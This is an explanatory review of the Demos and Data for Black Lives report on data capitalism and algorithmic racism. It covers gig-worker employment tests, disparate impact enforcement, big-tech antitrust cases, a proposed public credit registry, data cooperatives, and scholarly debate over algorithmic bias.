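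Duties to moderate content could work against the report's other recommendations. In the report, the writer and digital rights activist Cory Doctorow warns that such duties may entrench the largest platforms. Facebook can pay for thousands of moderators and software to help them, but a small rival may not be able to, so a rule meant to restrain Facebook could protect it from competition. Legislators could exempt small platforms, though a growing platform would then face a sudden cost when it became too large for the exemption.

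For gig workers, Milner and Traub support a three-part test of who counts as an employee. Under the test, usually called the ABC test, a worker is an employee unless the company can show all of the following:

- the worker is free from its control in doing the work;
- the work is outside the company's usual business;
- the worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

A ride-hailing company would struggle with the second part of the test, because driving passengers is its business. Employees have rights that contractors lack, including a minimum wage, overtime pay and legal protection when they form a union. The test would therefore give drivers power over the companies whose apps assign their work. It also puts the burden of proof on the company, which holds the data about how it directs drivers.

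California wrote the test into law in 2019. In 2020, voters approved Proposition 22, which let app-based drivers remain contractors. The state's supreme court upheld it in July 2024. A federal bill, the PRO Act, would use the same test to decide which workers have union rights. The House passed it in March 2021, but the Senate did not.

Employee status would not end surveillance. Amazon's warehouse workers are already employees, and the company tracks their pauses through a system called Time off Task. Chris Smalls, the fired worker who spoke at the report's launch, said Amazon watched its workers constantly but would not share basic data on their exposure to COVID-19. Traub wrote that Smalls called for the PRO Act because he wanted workers to be able to organise. In April 2022 the union he led won an election at the Staten Island warehouse where he had worked.

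### The retreat from disparate impact

Milner and Traub define algorithmic racism by its results. The closest concept in American law is disparate impact, under which a neutral rule can be unlawful discrimination if it harms a protected group without sufficient justification. In an employment case, workers must first show that a practice, such as a hiring test, causes a racial disparity, but they don't have to prove that anyone intended it. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the workers can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

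In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact liability and to begin removing it from their regulations. That November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees consumer lending, proposed removing the doctrine from its rules on credit discrimination. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money, and in January 2026 the housing department proposed dropping its disparate impact regulations.

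An executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act also allows such claims. Private plaintiffs can still sue, as Derek Mobley is doing in the Workday case. But an applicant sees only her own rejection, and has to find out how a program treated thousands of other people before she can show a disparity. Federal agencies can demand those records without a judge's permission to sue. The agencies' withdrawal makes disclosure rules more valuable, because private plaintiffs now have to do more of the enforcement.

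### Breaking up the largest companies

The structural changes the report recommends include tougher antitrust enforcement and breaking up large technology companies. Smaller companies have less power over workers, customers and competitors, and people with alternatives can leave. The federal government had already sued Google and Facebook when the report came out, and has since sued Amazon and Apple.

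| Case | Begun | Later rulings and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, search | October 2020 | Judge found an illegal monopoly in August 2024, but in September 2025 refused to order the sale of the Chrome browser |
| Google, advertising technology | January 2023 | Judge found illegal monopolies in April 2025 |
| Meta (Facebook) | December 2020 | Judge ruled for Meta in November 2025 |
| Amazon | September 2023 | Judge set trial for February 2027 |
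| Apple | March 2024 | Judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2025 |

None of these cases is about race, and a win for the government would not necessarily give people any say over their data. In the search case, the judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which weakens Google by giving more companies information from people's searches.

Equifax, Experian and TransUnion hold credit records on more than 200 million Americans. Lenders are their customers and can choose among them, but the people in the files cannot. Increasing competition by splitting the three companies into six would not give those people a choice, so Traub proposes changing the ownership of credit reporting.

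### The public credit registry

*Establish a Public Credit Registry* (Traub, 2019) proposed that the CFPB run a registry to replace the private credit bureaus over seven years. Lenders that now report to any private bureau would have to report to the registry from its first day. Consumers could immediately stop lenders from sending their data to the private bureaus, and lenders could not penalise them for doing so. After seven years, the registry's records would go back as far as the bureaus' records do now, and lenders would have to use only the registry.

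The registry would publish its scoring formula and give people their reports and scores free at any time. It would freeze every file by default, so a lender would need the consumer's permission to see it. Employers, landlords and insurers could not use the data. People could dispute errors, appeal, and sue the registry as a last resort. The CFPB would fine lenders that kept sending the registry bad data.

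The federal government would gain power over lenders and take over the credit bureaus' role, and consumers would gain legal rights against the government. Traub objects that consumers cannot opt out of the private system or take their business elsewhere, but after the seven years they could not leave hers either. She relies instead on public accountability, and cites the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) as an agency that Americans already trust with their financial data. Her plan forbids the registry to share data with other agencies or to let officials use it in immigration decisions. In April 2025 the IRS agreed to give immigration authorities some taxpayers' addresses, which is a reason to put such a prohibition in the statute and let people sue if it is violated.

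A public registry could also reproduce the racial gap in credit scores, since it would record the same borrowing histories. Traub concedes this and thinks no credit reporting system can be free of racial disparity while it bases its predictions on a past shaped by structural racism, though a fairer one could reduce the gap.

She proposes several ways to reduce it. The registry would delete bad marks after four years instead of seven, so a woman who missed payments at 24 and then recovered would have a clean file at 28, not 31. It might ignore medical debt and missed payments on predatory loans. People could also choose to add rent, utility or bank records, which would help those who pay their bills on time but have borrowed little.

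The last idea depends on reporting being voluntary. Bakker's team found that unpaid utility and phone bills were the most common early source of serious delinquency, so compulsory reporting could lower many Black consumers' scores. Voluntary reporting has a less obvious risk, which is that if reliable payers opt in, the formula may end up penalizing people who don't. A public registry could rule out that penalty, and outsiders could check because the registry would publish its formula.

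If an old default still predicts a new one, deleting it will also leave lenders knowing less about the borrower, and they may charge everyone in a score band slightly more. Traub expects the registry to be more accurate overall than the bureaus because it would correct errors and use better data, but nobody has tested this. Many countries in Asia and Europe have public registries, though she notes that most exist to keep lenders stable rather than to serve consumers.

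The registry came closer to national policy than most of the report's other ideas, even before the report was published. Fortune (2020) reported that President-elect Joe Biden had adopted the Demos proposal. Six weeks after *Data Capitalism and Algorithmic Racism* appeared, Traub was one of five witnesses at a hearing on credit reporting, according to the House Financial Services Committee.

The committee was considering a weaker version of Traub's plan, the National Credit Reporting Agency Act, which would have set up a public registry alongside the private bureaus. Consumers could have chosen between them, a choice the full plan would eventually remove. But if people with poor private records moved to the public registry first, lenders might treat a public file as a warning. Traub welcomed the bill and urged Congress to pass it together with the Comprehensive CREDIT Act, which would have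 reformed the private bureaus.

Congress enacted neither bill, and the United States still has no public registry for consumer credit. The plan to remove medical debt from credit reports has been achieved in part by other means. The three credit bureaus stopped listing paid medical debts in 2022 and medical debts under $500 in 2023. The CFPB issued a rule in January 2025 to remove the rest, but a federal court in Texas threw it out that July. The CFPB would have housed the registry, but its ability to do so is now doubtful. In February 2025, its acting director told staff to stop nearly all work.

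### Data trusts and cooperatives

On governance, Milner and Traub consider ways for people to control data collectively. In a data trust, trustees control pooled data and owe a legal duty to the people it concerns. In a data cooperative, the members own the organisation and vote on what it does. *Data Cooperatives* (Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher, 2025) treats the two as distinct models. A trust takes less of people's time, but they depend on the trustees' judgement. Members of a cooperative can vote on decisions themselves, though this gives them little control if few take part.

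MIDATA, a Swiss health data cooperative, still operates, and its website, *My Data*, carries news from 2026. People store encrypted health records in an account, decide which research projects may see them, and can withdraw them at any time. Account holders can also join the cooperative, which lets them vote at its general assembly and help elect the ethics board that reviews researchers' requests. MIDATA is a nonprofit and reinvests any surplus in its services. The model gives patients power over researchers who want their records, but not over an insurer or employer that gets its data elsewhere.

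Driver's Seat, a cooperative based in Portland, Oregon, tried to do something similar for gig workers. Its free app showed drivers which gig companies were paying best in their area, then logged their time, miles and pay. Users who became members were eligible for a share of the profits and a seat on the elected board, according to the Rockefeller Foundation. Drivers could use the figures to choose between Uber and Lyft, but the cooperative had no way to make either company pay more.

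In March 2024 the Platform Co-op Directory listed Driver's Seat with ten members and named funding and competition for market share as its challenges. Project Liberty's newsletter *What is a data co-op?* (2025) reported that the cooperative had not been financially sustainable and survived as part of a research initiative at Princeton University. The newsletter wrongly describes Driver's Seat as a ride-hailing platform, so its account deserves some caution, but it is consistent with the directory's entry. Project Liberty also admits that there are few successful data cooperatives despite how much has been written about them.

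Pooled data has proved more useful to drivers in Colorado. Researchers and a rideshare union there built a tool called FairFare to estimate the share of each passenger's fare that the platform keeps. Over 18 months, 45 drivers volunteered data on more than 76,000 trips. Organisers said the results influenced the wording and passage of a 2024 state law that makes rideshare companies disclose more about fares and pay. The sample was small and perhaps unusual, and the organisers were judging their own campaign. But the drivers needed only enough evidence to persuade legislators, who could compel Uber to disclose more. They didn't have to build a profitable business or persuade the company to bargain with them.

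## How was the report received, and where does it stand in the debate on algorithmic accountability?

Most of the people who used the report for definitions and policy ideas already shared its concerns. The three articles that discussed it at length were sympathetic, and none checked the report's claims against its sources.

Nonprofit Quarterly placed the report in a history that begins with the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Many were skilled operators who wanted trained, decently paid people to run the machines. They lost, and British workers won a share of the benefits only later in the century, through trade unions. The comparison fits Milner and Traub, whose objection is also to who controls a technology rather than to the technology itself. But unions won those gains without owning the factories, so bargaining power may matter more than ownership.

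MediaPost, an advertising trade publication, covered the report in an interview with LeBaron Sims of Demos. The article leaves out the proposal that would affect its readers most, a ban or tax on targeted advertising. It also says Facebook was "found guilty" in March 2019 of selling lists that let advertisers exclude people by race, but no court had found that. Milner and Traub cite a charge by the housing department and a settlement with civil rights groups.

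On the public health blog The Pump Handle, the sociologist Cheryl Holzmeyer recommended the report to people working on health equity. Holzmeyer (2021) wanted them to add technology to "Health in All Policies", an approach that brings health into decisions on matters such as transport and land use. Amazon's quotas and tracking, for example, can affect warehouse workers' physical and mental health.

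In 2021 Access Now and 24 other civil rights and consumer groups also cited the report in a letter asking the FTC to write rules on commercial data practices and set up an office of civil rights. It is their first source on discrimination by automated systems, followed by *Help Wanted*. Milner and Traub took their commuting example from *Help Wanted*, so the two sources are not fully independent.

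Researchers also cited the report. Leslie, Katell and colleagues (2022) used its definition of data capitalism and its list of policies in *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice*, their review for the Alan Turing Institute in Britain of work on how the use of data affects social justice. They misquoted "a feature, not a bug" as "a tool, not a bug", which makes the racism sound more deliberate. In 2023 the AI Now Institute's *Racial Equity & Tech Policy* cited the report in a footnote and named Data for Black Lives among the groups that had long led work on the subject.

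### Four views of one hospital program

People who agree that an algorithm has harmed Black people may still disagree about what went wrong. In one well-known case, a commercial program helped choose patients for extra care. *Promoting racial equity in digital health* explains that the program used the cost of patients' care to estimate how much care they needed. Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

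Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who exposed the problem in 2019, treated it as a bias that could be measured and corrected. They worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, and the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, fell by 84 percent. This result is the best argument for correction, because it shows that correction can help people soon, without a new law or a new owner.

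A fault must be found before it can be corrected, though. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper, points out that bias can enter when people gather data, design an algorithm or build a model. Testing for racial bias also usually requires data on race, and *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) examines the risks of collecting it. Critical race scholars have a more basic objection. According to *Algorithmic harms and digital ageism in the use of surveillance technologies*, they argue that such bias is no accident, because racism is profitable. The hospital program is weak evidence for this view, since its maker helped to fix it.

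Other makers may not help, but a company has to comply with the law whether or not it cares about the problem. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution argues for enforcing civil rights law against technology companies, and for updating it because the current laws are not fully adequate. The groups that wrote to the FTC proposed a rule requiring companies that use machine learning on personal data to check, before release and regularly afterwards, that the system does not shut people out of opportunities because of race or another protected characteristic. Such a rule could have exposed the hospital program's bias before anyone used it. But it needs a government willing to enforce it, and federal agencies have been withdrawing from disparate impact cases.

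Nathan Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) starts from privacy, an approach based on the idea that a company cannot misuse records it never had. In the ACLU's response to an FTC consultation that opened in 2022, he said companies had huge profit motives to collect as much personal information as possible, and that neither existing privacy laws nor self-regulation had kept up.

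This doesn't have to mean asking each person for consent. In the same consultation, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, instead recommended data minimisation, which means collecting no more than a task requires, and limits on how companies may use data afterwards. Such limits would protect everyone, including people who never read a privacy policy, so they avoid much of Milner and Traub's objection to individual control. But they would not have fixed the hospital program, because insurers need records of what they spend, and the corrected version also used more sensitive information about patients' illnesses.

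Milner and Traub want to redistribute control over data. In their view, patients and their communities should help decide what the hospital program predicts and whether to use it at all. The argument is that the other three approaches leave those decisions with the institution, which can bring back a harmful practice when the researchers or regulators move on. Milner and Traub also borrow from the civil rights approach by defining algorithmic racism by its results and proposing to prohibit the use of personal data to discriminate.

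But collective control would not replace the other approaches. A board of patients might have seen nothing wrong with predicting costs. Obermeyer's team found the problem by comparing scores with medical records, and a patients' board would need someone to do the same.

### Kapczynski and Viljoen

Two legal scholars have made arguments close to the report's, in more detail. One is Amy Kapczynski, a Yale law professor, who reviewed Shoshana Zuboff's book on surveillance capitalism in *The Law of Informational Capitalism* (2020). Kapczynski thinks Zuboff worries so much about individual autonomy that she neglects monopoly and inequality. Zuboff admires Apple, which collects less data than Google, and says little about Amazon's power over its workers. She also writes as if surveillance threatened everyone equally. Kapczynski expects some of the worst harm to fall on disabled people who lose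 support because of automated programs, and on defendants assessed by flawed bail algorithms.

She also doubts that targeted advertising is as powerful as Zuboff fears. In the most significant study she found, advertisers gained about one extra purchase for every 7,700 people targeted, and critics thought even that might be too high. If targeted ads barely change what people buy, manipulation by Facebook may be a small problem, but a Black family who never see an ad there for a house still lose the chance to apply for it.

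Milner and Traub trace corporate power to slavery and white supremacy, while Kapczynski traces it to law, including trade secrecy, contracts and constitutional rights. Her account is more useful for predicting what will happen to the report's proposals. If a state orders a company to publish its scoring formula, the company may claim that the state has taken its property. If the state restricts the sale of data, data brokers may claim a right to free speech. The report says policy decisions created data capitalism, and Kapczynski identifies many of them.

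Salomé Viljoen, in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), develops the argument that one person's data can affect strangers. She sees this effect as central to data collection, because companies collect data mainly to learn how people with shared characteristics behave. She considers two popular reforms, which would let people sell their data as property or give them stronger personal rights over it. Both leave each person to decide about their own data, so neither represents the other people affected by that decision. Paying drivers for their records, for example, would not protect a newcomer whose insurance went up because of those records.

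Viljoen therefore wants democratic institutions to govern many kinds of data as a collective resource. Like Milner and Traub, she counts inequality as a harm in its own right, but she is more open about the difficulties. Any use of data produces winners and losers, and institutions have to balance the majority's wishes against the interests of minorities. The report calls for democratic control without resolving this conflict. In a mostly white city, a majority might vote for predictive policing in Black neighbourhoods, and democratic control would then take power from a company without giving it to the people the police watch.

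Other writers have applied similar ideas to lending and race. Wu (2023) blames discrimination by artificial intelligence in credit markets on unjust relations of data production, rather than on irresponsible lenders or a lack of transparency. McMillan Cottom, in *Where Platform Capitalism and Racial Capitalism Meet*, argues that scholars should study racism online by tracing where money goes. This approach is closer than Wu's to Milner and Traub's starting point because it puts race at the centre of the economic argument.

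### "Abolish Big Data"

Milner's best-known slogan, "Abolish Big Data", calls for dismantling the structures that concentrate data in a few hands and giving the power of that data to the people who need it most. In *Abolish Big Data*, a March 2020 talk at the research institute Data & Society, she said "This is not a call to end the use of all data". She compared it to prison abolition, whose supporters want to replace prisons with other ways of holding people to account.

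Her examples come from Miami. As a high school student, she and other young people surveyed more than 600 students about suspensions and arrests after school officials dismissed their complaints. They turned the findings into a comic book, and many of the students learned from it that their troubles were part of a national pattern. She says her later survey of 300 Miami mothers led within months to changes at the city's public hospital that might otherwise have taken years.

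These campaigns are good evidence that data can help people with little power. But they used small, voluntary surveys, and nobody had to take control of the hospital's own records. Data for Black Lives came closer to the slogan when it asked Facebook, in an open letter, to give Black researchers and communities access to the company's data.

Milner also wants to abolish certain stories people tell with data, especially about risk. In 1995 the political scientist John DiIulio warned of a coming generation of young "superpredators". He later retracted the prediction, but by then it had helped justify harsher criminal laws. Changing who controls data would not by itself prevent such mistakes, because the new owners could misread it too.

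### Are algorithms worse than people?

The main argument against the report's pessimism is that the people algorithms replace also discriminate, often more. *Translational Health Disparities Research in a Data-Rich World* describes research suggesting that algorithmic mortgage lending may be less biased than face-to-face lending, although Black and Latino borrowers pay higher interest rates under both. Robert Bartlett and colleagues estimated in a 2019 working paper that lenders charged these borrowers about 0.08 percentage points more on home purchase loans, and that online lenders using algorithms discriminated 40 percent less than face-to-face lenders.

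Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found similar evidence about bail when they used New York City records to compare judges' decisions with those a program would have made. They estimated that the program could jail up to 42 percent fewer people without more defendants missing court, while also reducing racial disparities. This was a simulation, and real judges might ignore the program or use it selectively.

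Algorithms can also be easier to audit than human decision-makers. An investigator can give a program the same application twice, changing only the applicant's name or address, and see whether the result changes. A human manager would notice the repeated application, and may not know the reasons for her own decisions. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) adds that algorithms can reveal existing discrimination, as when a program finds gender stereotypes in a collection of stock photos.

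Milner and Traub could reply that an audit requires access, and the companies decide who gets it. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) notes that opaque systems make results hard to contest for the people affected, regulators and sometimes even developers. A rejected applicant cannot rerun the program with a different address. Removing race from the data would not help either, as the commuting example showed. In one comparison described in the health disparities paper, a machine-learning model reconstructed the association between race and mortgage default almost perfectly from borrowers' other characteristics. Data for Black Lives wants companies to consider the history behind their data instead of trying to be "race-blind".

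This is a good reply to the claim about audits, but it doesn't address the evidence on outcomes. The report's definition of algorithmic racism doesn't compare a program with what it replaced. Suppose a bank's loan officers overcharge Black borrowers by $100 a year, and a program that replaces them overcharges by $60. The program may fit the definition because it still reproduces a racial disparity, yet Black borrowers are better off with it. The bank may also gain power, because borrowers can no longer argue with a loan officer. Milner and Traub treat racial disparity and concentrated power as parts of one problem, but in this example the disparity shrinks while the bank's power may grow, and the report gives no way to weigh the two.

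### Work since 2021

Traub, of Demos, testified to Congress about the credit registry soon after the report appeared. Sims later told MediaPost that members of the public should sit on boards overseeing technology companies.

Akina Younge, who helped make the report's website, moved to the Center on Race and Digital Justice. In November 2022 the centre and four other groups submitted comments to the FTC's consultation, according to the Immigrant Defense Project (2022). In MediaJustice's *Racial Justice Advocates Unite to Demand FTC Address Discriminatory Data Practices*, Younge blamed "the system of racial capitalism our country is built on" and asked the FTC to repair past harms as well as prevent new ones.

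Data for Black Lives has kept working on the subject. Milner testified to California's reparations task force about discrimination in technology in January 2022. The organisation has held a congressional briefing on artificial intelligence and civil rights with Senator Cory Booker, and runs the #NoMoreDataWeapons campaign against harmful uses of AI in criminal justice. Its third conference, held in Miami in November 2024, included an opening panel called "AI for Liberation" and a workshop on putting public datasets to good use.
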